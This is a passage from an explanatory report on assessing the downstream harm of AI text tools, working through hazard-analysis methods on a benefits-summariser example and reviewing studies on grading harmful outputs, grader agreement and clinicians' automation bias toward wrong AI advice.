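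The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Each person, team or program gets a box, with the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down show instructions and decisions, and arrows pointing up show information coming back. Managers set rules and targets for the caseworker, who decides whether the claimant gets paid. The claimant's letters and medical reports go back up through the post room and the summariser. An arrow labelled "read the full file" shows only that managers have given that instruction. Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not guarantee obedience, so the analyst has to ask separately what happens when caseworkers don't comply.

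In this diagram, the summary is information and the caseworker's decision is the control action, but advice can influence a decision so strongly that the analyst needs to check both. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* therefore examines the actions of both the diagnostic software and the clinician. In the third step, the analyst considers when it would be unsafe to take each action, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

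| | The summary | The decision to stop payment |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Omits the report, so the caseworker sees no good reason | Caseworker stops payment to someone who could not have attended |
| Withheld | Tool rejects a badly scanned file, and a hurried caseworker decides from the application form | Payments continue after the claimant takes a job, and she later owes the money back |
| Early or late | Tool writes it on Monday, the report arrives on Tuesday, and the caseworker decides on Friday | Caseworker stops payment before her deadline to reply |
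| Lasts too long | The old version stays in the file after a correction | The stop remains in force for weeks after the report turns up, because another team has to lift it |

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. With Monday's summary, the cause is that the agency never arranged for new evidence to cancel an old summary. The summary was accurate when the tool wrote it, the post room scanned the report promptly, and the caseworker read what was on the screen. An analyst who looks only for failures in the summariser's text could easily miss this gap. Other causes may include misleading text or automation bias.

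In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried the hazard analysis method STPA on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. GPT-4o suggested ideas and the researchers selected among them. They listed 20 groups with a stake in the tool, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails, and 145 losses. They derived 1,159 hazards from these losses and merged them into 50. Some were obvious, but they would not have expected others, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. When they examined their proposed safeguard, a monitoring dashboard, they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it.

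The exercise also shows how an analysis can become unmanageable. Its fifty hazards far exceed the rough maximum of seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three. They concede that without software support the work can feel like bureaucratic paperwork. A model can produce a thousand hazards in minutes for less than two dollars, but people then have to judge which ones matter, and they can easily overlook the disability report in a long list of trivial entries.

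### Bow-ties and event trees

A *bow-tie* diagram shows the safeguards around one particular error. As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains, the analyst writes the unwanted event in the centre, its possible causes on the left and its effects on the right. Safeguards on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right limit the damage if it happens.

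For the benefits tool, the event in the centre is the caseworker receiving a summary without the disability report. The causes might be a poor scan, a file too long for the model to handle well, or a prompt that asks only about attendance. Better scanning addresses only the first of these, but a list of all the documents in the file, marking those the summary does not cite, could expose the omission whatever its cause. The right side shows the stopped payment, the rent arrears and the refused housing application, along with safeguards such as a phone call to the claimant or an appeal.

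Lee and colleagues had each of their 35 developers draw a bow-tie diagram for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. Fourteen described automated checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly, and seven limited its autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise its actions. Developers said that they lacked reliable ways to tell whether such measures worked. The paper's examples of consequences, which go on the right-hand side of the diagram, were incorrect outputs, security incidents and loss of users' trust. Those endpoints make sense for a company studying its product, but an assessment of downstream harm should put the incorrect output in the centre, because a diagram that ends with it leaves out the effects on the claimant.

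An *event tree* covers the right-hand half in more detail. It starts from the error and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In the benefits case the agency might phone the claimant before any stop takes effect:

| Caseworker opens the report? | Phone call reveals the disability? | Claimant appeals in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Payment continues |
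| No | Yes | Not needed | Payment continues |
| No | No | Yes | Payment resumes after a gap of some weeks |
| No | No | No | Payment stays stopped; arrears and possible eviction |

The assessor can later put a probability on each branch, but even without numbers can use the tree to check whether the safeguards are independent. The last safeguard is the appeal, which requires the claimant to read a letter, remember the deadline and reply. The injury that made her miss the appointments makes her likely to miss the deadline too. Similarly, a supervisor who checks the decision against the summary will miss the report for the same reason the caseworker did. The phone call is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the summary or on her dealing with a letter.

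Leveson and Thomas object that event trees and similar methods treat an accident as a chain in which each event depends only on its neighbours. These methods also require failures to follow a stable probability, which Leveson and Thomas say is untrue of people and software. Their objection is strongest against multiplying probabilities down the tree as if the branches were independent. It is weaker against the diagram itself, since an analyst can write a shared cause next to the branches it affects, although the method doesn't require anyone to look for one.

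### Using the methods together

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more. They are not neutral, because one of them invented STPA. *Beyond the ML Model* reports more modest results. For the preparation of training data, the researchers found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA, and the two lists overlapped. STPA added problems between teams, such as ethics staff sending their filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use them. The same lead analyst applied both methods, spending 10 to 12 hours per method on each part of the system, so ideas from one method could have carried over to the other.

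Combining methods is normal practice elsewhere. Among the studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 11 used fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its causes, and nine of those used them alongside FMEA. Six used STPA. For a summariser, a reasonable division of labour is to use STPA for the whole service, FMEA for the text the model produces, and bow-ties for the few errors that could do the most damage. The benefits agency might end up with these five hazards:

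| Hazard | Path to harm | Safeguard before the decision | Safeguard after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits the disability report | Caseworker sees no good reason and stops the payment | List of all documents, marking those the summary does not cite | Phone call before the stop takes effect |
| Report arrives after the summary | Caseworker decides from an outdated summary | Software withdraws the summary when new evidence arrives | Second look at the file before the payment run |
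| Summary opens with the unanswered letters and ends with her apology by phone | Caseworker takes her for uncooperative | Template that puts each explanation beside the lapse it explains | Supervisor compares the reasons given with her own account |
| Housing team relies on the summary | Team sees no medical need and refuses priority housing | Access for benefits staff only | List of recipients, so that a correction reaches them |
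| Caseworker asks the tool whether to stop the payment | Tool recommends a stop without having used the report | Tool gives page references and no verdicts | Supervisor checks the decision against the original documents |

An FMEA of the text should find the omission and the misleading order. The late report is a typical STPA finding. The assessor can identify the housing team just by listing everyone with access to the file, and can discover the request for a verdict by watching how caseworkers work. A bow-tie diagram of the omission shows that the document list protects against several causes at once, so its failure would matter more than a failure of better scanning.

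None of these published applications followed a system into use to see which predicted hazards occurred. They show that analysts can produce plausible lists, some with entries that surprised the analysts themselves, but not how complete the lists are. The agency could partly test its map against known errors by checking whether it contains a path for each past decision that the agency reversed on appeal.

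Safeguards also change the system, so the assessor has to repeat the analysis after adding them. If the document list marks thirty uncited pages in every file, caseworkers will soon stop reading it. If payments must continue until someone reaches the claimant by phone, people who have changed their number may build up overpayments that the agency later claims back. The agency could write off these debts, or it could limit how long payments continue and send someone to visit the claimant before the limit is reached.

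## Grading wrong outputs by the harm they could do

In the failure table for the benefits summariser, an analyst gave the omitted disability report a severity of 9 based only on their own judgement. An assessor can support such scores better by running the system on realistic cases and asking experts how much each wrong output would harm the affected person if someone acted on it. These grades measure potential harm, since nobody acts on the outputs during the exercise.

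Most of the published work is medical, partly because medicine had scales for grading harm to patients long before language models. A benefits agency can use the same method, but it will probably have to write its own scale.

### What an error count hides

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontics questions to five language models and found unsupported content in 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%). Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained something they thought could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a protocol that does not exist. The most common fault by far was a reference they could not verify. In 78 answers, the only fault was a reference they could not verify because the database request had failed, so these cases are not evidence about the models' accuracy.

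The total also exaggerates the differences between models. The share of answers with any unsupported content ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, but the share with clinically serious content ranged only from 10% to 16%. A clinic that chose a model by the total would mostly be comparing how the models cite references. Llama gave 10.8 references per answer, about half of them untraceable, while Opus gave 3.0 and got most of them right.

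Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, which slightly overstates the result, since only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 change places. The relative gap between the best and worst models didn't shrink either. Llama's rate was 1.4 times that of Opus on the first measure and 1.6 times on the second, although the study was too small to tell any two models apart on serious content. The total was a passable guide to which model produced more serious content, but a very poor guide to how much to expect.

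The 13% rate comes mostly from 45 questions that contained a trap, such as an invented bracket system or measurement. Of the 65 serious answers, 60 were responses to these questions. On the other questions the rate was 1.8%, partly because the main category of serious error could only apply to questions with a trap. Severity was assigned to whole categories of error, none of which covers omissions, and no outside clinician graded the individual answers. Redrawing the boundary of "serious" in six ways gave rates from 11.4% to 43.6%.

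### Realistic cases and a scale written in advance

*First, do NOHARM* was more careful with both the cases and the grades. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care physician writes to a specialist about a patient. The researchers narrowed 16,399 of these to 100, ten in each of ten specialties. Physicians changed details that might identify a patient, and the researchers kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended care. The cases keep some of the gaps and distractions of real notes, which exam questions usually lack.

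For each case, the specialists also picked ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which produced another 1,000 versions. Every model did worse on these versions, so testing only one tidy version of each case will make a system look more dependable than it is.

Referred cases are puzzling but seldom urgent, so the results may not hold for emergencies or routine visits. The benefits agency would do better to draw past files at random, including long and badly scanned ones, and then add a batch of rare but dangerous cases, such as those of claimants with memory loss. It should report the two batches separately, because a rate measured on files chosen for their difficulty is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary week.

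The assessor should write the scale before anyone sees the outputs. Otherwise it is too easy to set the threshold for "severe" just above the errors of a favoured system. *NOHARM* goes further by having physicians grade possible actions rather than a model's finished answers. Eight models suggested things a doctor might do in each case, sensible or not, and the researchers merged the suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians independently scored each option, giving 12,747 ratings. The same ratings apply to any system tested later, and graders cannot favour a particular product.

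Each action is scored from 1 to 9. A 9 marks an action the patient badly needs, so omitting it is a potentially severe error. Omitting an action scored 8 is a moderate error, and omitting one scored 7 is a mild error. Recommending an action scored 1 is a potentially severe error, recommending a 2 is moderate, and recommending a 3 is mild. Scores from 4 to 6 mean that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain, and they carry no harm grade. The scale therefore treats omissions and bad recommendations as equally capable of harming the patient.

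Three grades with examples may be enough for a smaller exercise. The middle column is based on definitions used in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026). The right-hand column shows what the benefits agency might write.

| Grade | Eye care | Benefits summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Antibiotic drops for a clearly viral infection | Claimant has to send a document again |
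| Moderate | Delayed treatment, with a loss of sight that is not permanent | Payment stops for some weeks and she borrows to pay the rent |
| Severe | Observation when a detaching retina needs urgent surgery | Payment stays stopped and she loses her home |

Misaghi and colleagues grade an error by the maximum harm that could follow from it. That works in the retinal case, but in the benefits case almost any stopped payment could conceivably end in eviction, so nearly every error would be graded severe. For its own scale, the agency has to define how likely an outcome must be before it can determine the grade.

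### Severe errors in specialist consultations

One *NOHARM* case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose for now and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and close monitoring. *NOHARM* presents Gemini's answer as weaker because a second reaction could be worse, but the answer sounds careful, and a reader without specialist knowledge could easily accept it.

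The highest rate of potentially severe errors, 24.6% of cases, comes from a test of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Asking for a complete answer improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, so an assessor should test a system with the instructions its users will give it.

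Medical knowledge tests are a poor substitute for grading wrong outputs by the harm they could do. Models score near the maximum on the older tests, so those tests can't distinguish a system that makes severe errors in 3% of cases from one that makes them in 20%.

The figures depend on the version of the study. Misaghi and colleagues cite the December 2025 version, which reported potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases across 31 models and put the share of omissions at 76.6%. The maximum in the later version is higher, but the researchers tested a different set of models, so the increase doesn't mean that models got worse.

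*NOHARM* also combines its results into one score, which weights a moderate harm 8 times and a severe harm 24 times as heavily as a mild one. The researchers chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, and nobody measured whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The plain rate of severe errors is easier to defend as a basis for approval, although it describes only these 100 cases and does not predict events in a clinic.

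### Grading people on the same cases

An error rate of 3% could be alarming or excellent, depending on how well the work is done now. *NOHARM*'s hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, at 37%, is a weak baseline. An approver needs to compare the system with the people who currently do the job, and *NOHARM* also gave its cases to 101 physicians.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written records with the hospital's own for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each wrote up the senior physician's first ward round from notes that other doctors had already made. Three senior emergency physicians graded all the records without knowing where each came from. The harm scale ran from 0 to 7, where 4 meant potential for permanent harm and 7 meant potential for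 death.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 25 | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Omissions per record | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Average harm score | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Records scoring 4 or more for harm | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek wrote the best records by overall quality and also the most dangerous ones. Its nearly perfect lists of possible diagnoses raised its quality score, but it left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations. The physicians also made errors, such as confusing milligrams with grams. Their records provide a baseline for judging whether eight high-harm records out of 256 is many or few.

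Zhu and colleagues report a significant difference in high-harm records (P = 0.02), but a standard chi-square test on the counts of 8, 5 and 2 gives a P-value of about 0.16, so chance could quite easily produce a difference of this size. They report no significant difference in average harm (F = 0.97), but the means and standard deviations in their published table imply a large one (F of about 12.6). If the table is right, the models' records were more harmful on average, and the evidence about the worst records is inconclusive.

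Comparing the rates of rare harms requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3.1% and 0.8%, a study would need roughly 550 records from each source, about twice as many as this one had.

### When graders disagree

All of this rests on the graders, and they often disagree about harm. Researchers usually report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

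Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful at random. They will both say "harmless" about 81 times and both say "harmful" about once, so they agree on about 82% of the answers but have a kappa of about zero.

Raw agreement on its own is close to useless when most outputs are harmless, because graders would often agree by chance. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, the study of medical answers in Hausa, raw agreement was 82.8%, but chance alone would have produced about 78%, so kappa was only 0.22. Misaghi and colleagues found almost the same raw agreement, 82.4%, on whether an answer about an eye patient was harmful. Their graders marked harm much more often, so chance would have produced agreement on only about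 56%, and kappa was 0.599.

The eye study's kappa fell to 0.369 for the severity of harm, which is usually labeled fair agreement, compared with moderate agreement on whether harm was present. The graders were two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini, given the same instructions and the same expert-written reference answers. The figures therefore show how much a result can depend on the grader, but not how well eye specialists would agree with one another.

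The study compared single models with *councils*, in which four models answer separately and rank each other's answers anonymously, and a chair model then writes a joint answer. For the strongest commercial models, Opus rated 22.5% of single answers and 10% of council answers as harmful, while the other judge, o4-mini, rated 33.2% and 19% as harmful. The rates from o4-mini were about ten points higher, but the council's rate was lower by a similar margin under both judges, 12.5 points with Opus and 14.25 with o4-mini.

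Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between systems. With Opus as judge, the open-source council was at 22% and one of its members, GLM 4.7, was at 31% on its own. With o4-mini as judge, the council was at 36% and GLM at 32%. The difference under o4-mini is small enough to be chance, but a hospital choosing between the council and GLM would still have got opposite advice depending on the judge.

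The number of errors graded severe also depends on how the grades are combined. Suppose three graders review 100 omissions. All three call 10 of them severe, exactly two call another 8 severe, and only one calls another 12 severe. The number of severe omissions is then 10 if the vote must be unanimous, 18 if a majority is enough, and 30 if one vote is enough. *NOHARM* requires unanimity and otherwise moves the error down a grade, so a majority rule could have raised its severe rates but not lowered them.

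*NOHARM* reports that its physicians agreed on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate options. Its definition of agreement allows scores of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action, which correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm if the action is not taken. The figure therefore shows that the physicians agreed about what to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful each omission would be.

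Grading mistakes distort results most when severe errors are rare. For example, one system might make severe errors in 1% of its outputs and another in 2%. A grader who catches all of them, but also wrongly marks 2% of the remaining outputs as severe, will report rates of about 3% and 4%. The second system makes severe errors twice as often, but its reported rate is only about a third higher.

### Getting better grades

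Some disagreement between raters comes from instructions that leave a question open. In the Hausa study, the first rater's flags put the rate of harmful answers from small, locally run models at 38%. The rate fell to 25% after the researchers decided when a garbled answer counts as harm and reviewed the 22 disputed answers. They say this second round doesn't count as a new test of agreement. A trial run on twenty or thirty outputs would probably have exposed the gap in the instructions before grading began.

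Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement among graders. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they raised agreement among non-specialist graders from 0.05 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Those graders were scoring qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, so the gain for severity may well be smaller.

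Missing information is another cause of disagreement between graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' grades of answers in HealthBench, a large test of health advice. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while real medical ambiguity made no difference. Filling these gaps makes cases less realistic, because real files have gaps too. *NOHARM* added clarifying details to some cases and acknowledges that this may have made them easier. One way to avoid this problem is to give the graders the whole file and the system only what it would see in use. Much disagreement will still remain, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation between doctors.

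A language model can do part of the grading if its task is narrow. In *NOHARM*, people decided how harmful each action was, and models only checked which of those actions an answer contained. On that task, the models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.804 and 0.784). In the eye study, the judges had to decide on harm directly, which is much harder, and their agreement was correspondingly worse.

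None of these remedies helps when experts have different priorities. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 model responses to invented messages about problems such as self-harm, delusions and addiction. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable value, and it was worst on suicide and self-harm. The raters differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

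Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would produce a number that none of them believes in, because they disagree in outlook and averaging only cancels random slips. Hiring more psychiatrists would not fix that, because the average would then depend on which outlook was more common among the recruits. Three raters are too few to show how common the problem is, but an assessor who finds such a pattern should report the harm rate under each view and let the approving official choose between them openly. Assessors should do the same when definitions are disputed, as with Allaf and Ozcan's six boundaries. A range such as "between 11% and 44%, depending on what counts as serious" gives the official more information than a single figure of 13%.

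### If someone follows the advice

Every grade of potential harm is based on the assumption that the reader does what the output says. This assumption is simple to apply to a bad recommendation, but it is often false. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 potentially harmful responses. Some of the outputs with the worst grades may be so absurd that nobody would follow them.

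For omissions, the assumption is stronger, because it means the reader takes no step that the output left out. A physician whose AI adviser omits a blood test may well order it anyway, so the large share of omissions in *NOHARM* probably overstates their share of the harm to experienced doctors' patients. Its software may also count a step as missing when the answer only implied it. But the benefits caseworker can't make up for the omission of a disability report she doesn't know about, so in her case the graded severity is close to the harm that would really occur.

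This is another reason to record severity in its own column. The *Principle-based Framework* merged likelihood and severity into a single four-point harm score, which is convenient for improving a model but makes the score depend on one guess about the people reading its outputs. If the benefits agency gives the summaries to its housing team next year, the severity grades for a stopped payment will still hold, but the agency will have to find out how often the new readers check the file.

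## Measuring how often users act on wrong outputs

A severity grade describes what would happen if someone acted on a wrong output, so the assessor also needs to know how often people do. Counting all the wrong decisions that follow wrong advice overstates that rate, because some users would have made the same mistake without the advice. Suppose the benefits summary omits the disability report and nine caseworkers in ten stop the payment. If six in ten would have missed page 52 anyway, the summary changed the decision of only three in ten.

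Experimenters have users answer each question twice, first alone and then after seeing advice that the experimenter knows to be right or wrong. The first answer serves as the baseline.

### Two measures of reliance

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After choosing an answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model answers using passages it retrieves from guidelines and a textbook. The physician rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody told the physicians that some of the advice was wrong.

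| Physician's first answer | CORA's advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The two middle rows come directly from the study, and the other two are calculated by subtraction from its totals. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of a user's wrong answers that they change to match correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of a user's correct answers that they keep despite wrong advice.

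$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\% \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

Someone who always followed the system would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. An ideal reader would score 100% on both. The self-reliance figure is imprecise because it is based on only 48 decisions (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%).

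Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. This gain doesn't show that they could handle wrong advice, because even a reader who never questions a system will improve if it is usually right. If the physicians had given in to the wrong advice all 48 times, their final accuracy would still have been 78.4%.

Of the 23 answers that physicians changed from right to wrong, only 17 followed wrong advice. In the other six, physicians abandoned a correct answer that CORA had endorsed, perhaps only because the form prompted them to reconsider. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the other changes may have had the same cause.

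### The share of wrong advice that a reader stops

Self-reliance is a flattering measure of human review, because it leaves out everyone who was wrong to begin with. CORA gave wrong advice in 92 decisions, and only 31 of them ended in a correct answer. The physicians therefore stopped about a third of the wrong advice:

$$\text{share stopped} = \frac{48}{92} \times \frac{31}{48} = 34\%$$

This is the share of readers who already had the right answer, multiplied by their self-reliance. (A reader who starts out wrong could also notice something in bad advice that leads them to the right answer, but that never happened here.)

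The physicians' first answers were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right and in only 52% of those where it was wrong. Some questions are hard for both people and software, so reviewers can be least accurate on the cases where the system's output needs correcting.

### Automation bias

In these measures, automation bias appears as low self-reliance combined with high AI reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that demonstrated this bias before language models were used in clinics. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to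 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Users can also be misled when a system fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Their median detection rate was 71% without the system and 39% with it. Similarly, if a summary doesn't mention a disability report, a caseworker could assume that there is nothing to find.

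People also defer to other people. Gaube and colleagues, whose study is also covered in Sánchez's review, gave physicians the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If caseworkers now rely on a colleague's notes about each file, the assessor should compare the summariser with those notes, because they also contain errors that people adopt.

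Asking users is a poor substitute for the experiment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes a test in which an AI system misclassified patients and swayed most physicians, whatever they thought of AI or of that system's reliability. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so students in these groups could tell that it had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped.

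### Citations, explanations and wording

The most worrying result in the dermatology study is that physicians gave up correct answers more often when CORA's citations, which are supposed to make checking easier, seemed to support a wrong one. When CORA was wrong and physicians thought none of its citations supported its answer, they kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the correct one in only 8 of 23.

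Relying on the citations was sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support in the citations and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians also adopted correct advice more often when a citation seemed to support it (76.9% versus 34.0%). But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer.

These figures do not measure the effect of adding a citation. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to believe it may have rated the passages generously. Wrong answers that attract plausible citations may also be more convincing even without them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supportive, merely relevant and contradictory passages, which would largely settle the question. For now, an assessor should not count citations as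 a safeguard without testing them on wrong answers.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised the form of the advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with diagnoses from GPT-4 that included its natural errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time if it came first in a ranked list of five. They did so about 30% of the time if GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and about as often if it set out its reasoning step by step.

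The radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. Some of that advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, while the first diagnosis on its ranked list was right in 65%. In cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The radiologists also gave only one answer per case, so the 80% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

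Advice can also mislead through its wording, even when its facts are right. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training answered licensing-exam questions before and after reading a model's analysis. Across eight models, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of trials. One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient with earwax after the analysis raised the possibility of unnoticed hearing loss.

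That average is a share of all trials, but participants could change an answer from right to wrong only if they had first got it right, and only 45.7% of their answers were right. As a share of those correct answers, the rate is about 6%. This combines trials in which the model was wrong, where participants changed 10.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones, with trials in which it was right, where they did this 5.6% of the time. The 5.6% is better evidence about the effect of presentation, although it may also include ordinary second thoughts. When Cheng and colleagues held the information constant and varied only the language, they used simulated decision-makers instead of people.

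### Feedback

The 10.3% implies self-reliance of almost 90%, far above the 65% in dermatology. One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn when to be wary.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers varied how often the assistant argued for the correct answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right was no more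 persuasive, at 38%.

The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and an assistant told to argue for an answer puts more pressure on users than a summariser does. The result is still worrying for the benefits agency. The caseworker who stops the payment may never hear about the disability report, because an appeal goes to another officer months later. She could read hundreds of summaries without learning which were wrong. The agency could give her some feedback by returning every overturned decision to her with the summary attached.

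### Training and warnings

Many organisations rely on training to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

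The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three faulty ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians did not look at the advice.

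The trial shows that physicians can be misled even after training. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't conclude from it that training is useless.

The same team then tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were faulty. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

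That is the most encouraging result for any of these safeguards, although the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The physicians got both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. An average score can also hide harm. A red light on sound advice may lead people to reject it, and a green light on faulty advice may reassure them, as a plausible citation seems to. An assessor should therefore measure AI reliance and self-reliance separately for each colour.

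Ratings by other models will also miss some errors. If those models are given only the same poor scan of page 52, they have no information that would reveal an error in the benefits summary. A plain disclaimer is easier to add but seems less effective. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how the public responds to medical advice from chatbots, found that the effect of disclaimers varied between scenarios and concluded that they are not a reliable safeguard.

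### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

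Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

Much of the loss came before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that users finally listed, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

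The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models. Newer models may ask better questions and make fewer bad suggestions, but that would not make people better at spotting the remaining bad ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong, but more accurate when it was right.

### Good advice that users ignore

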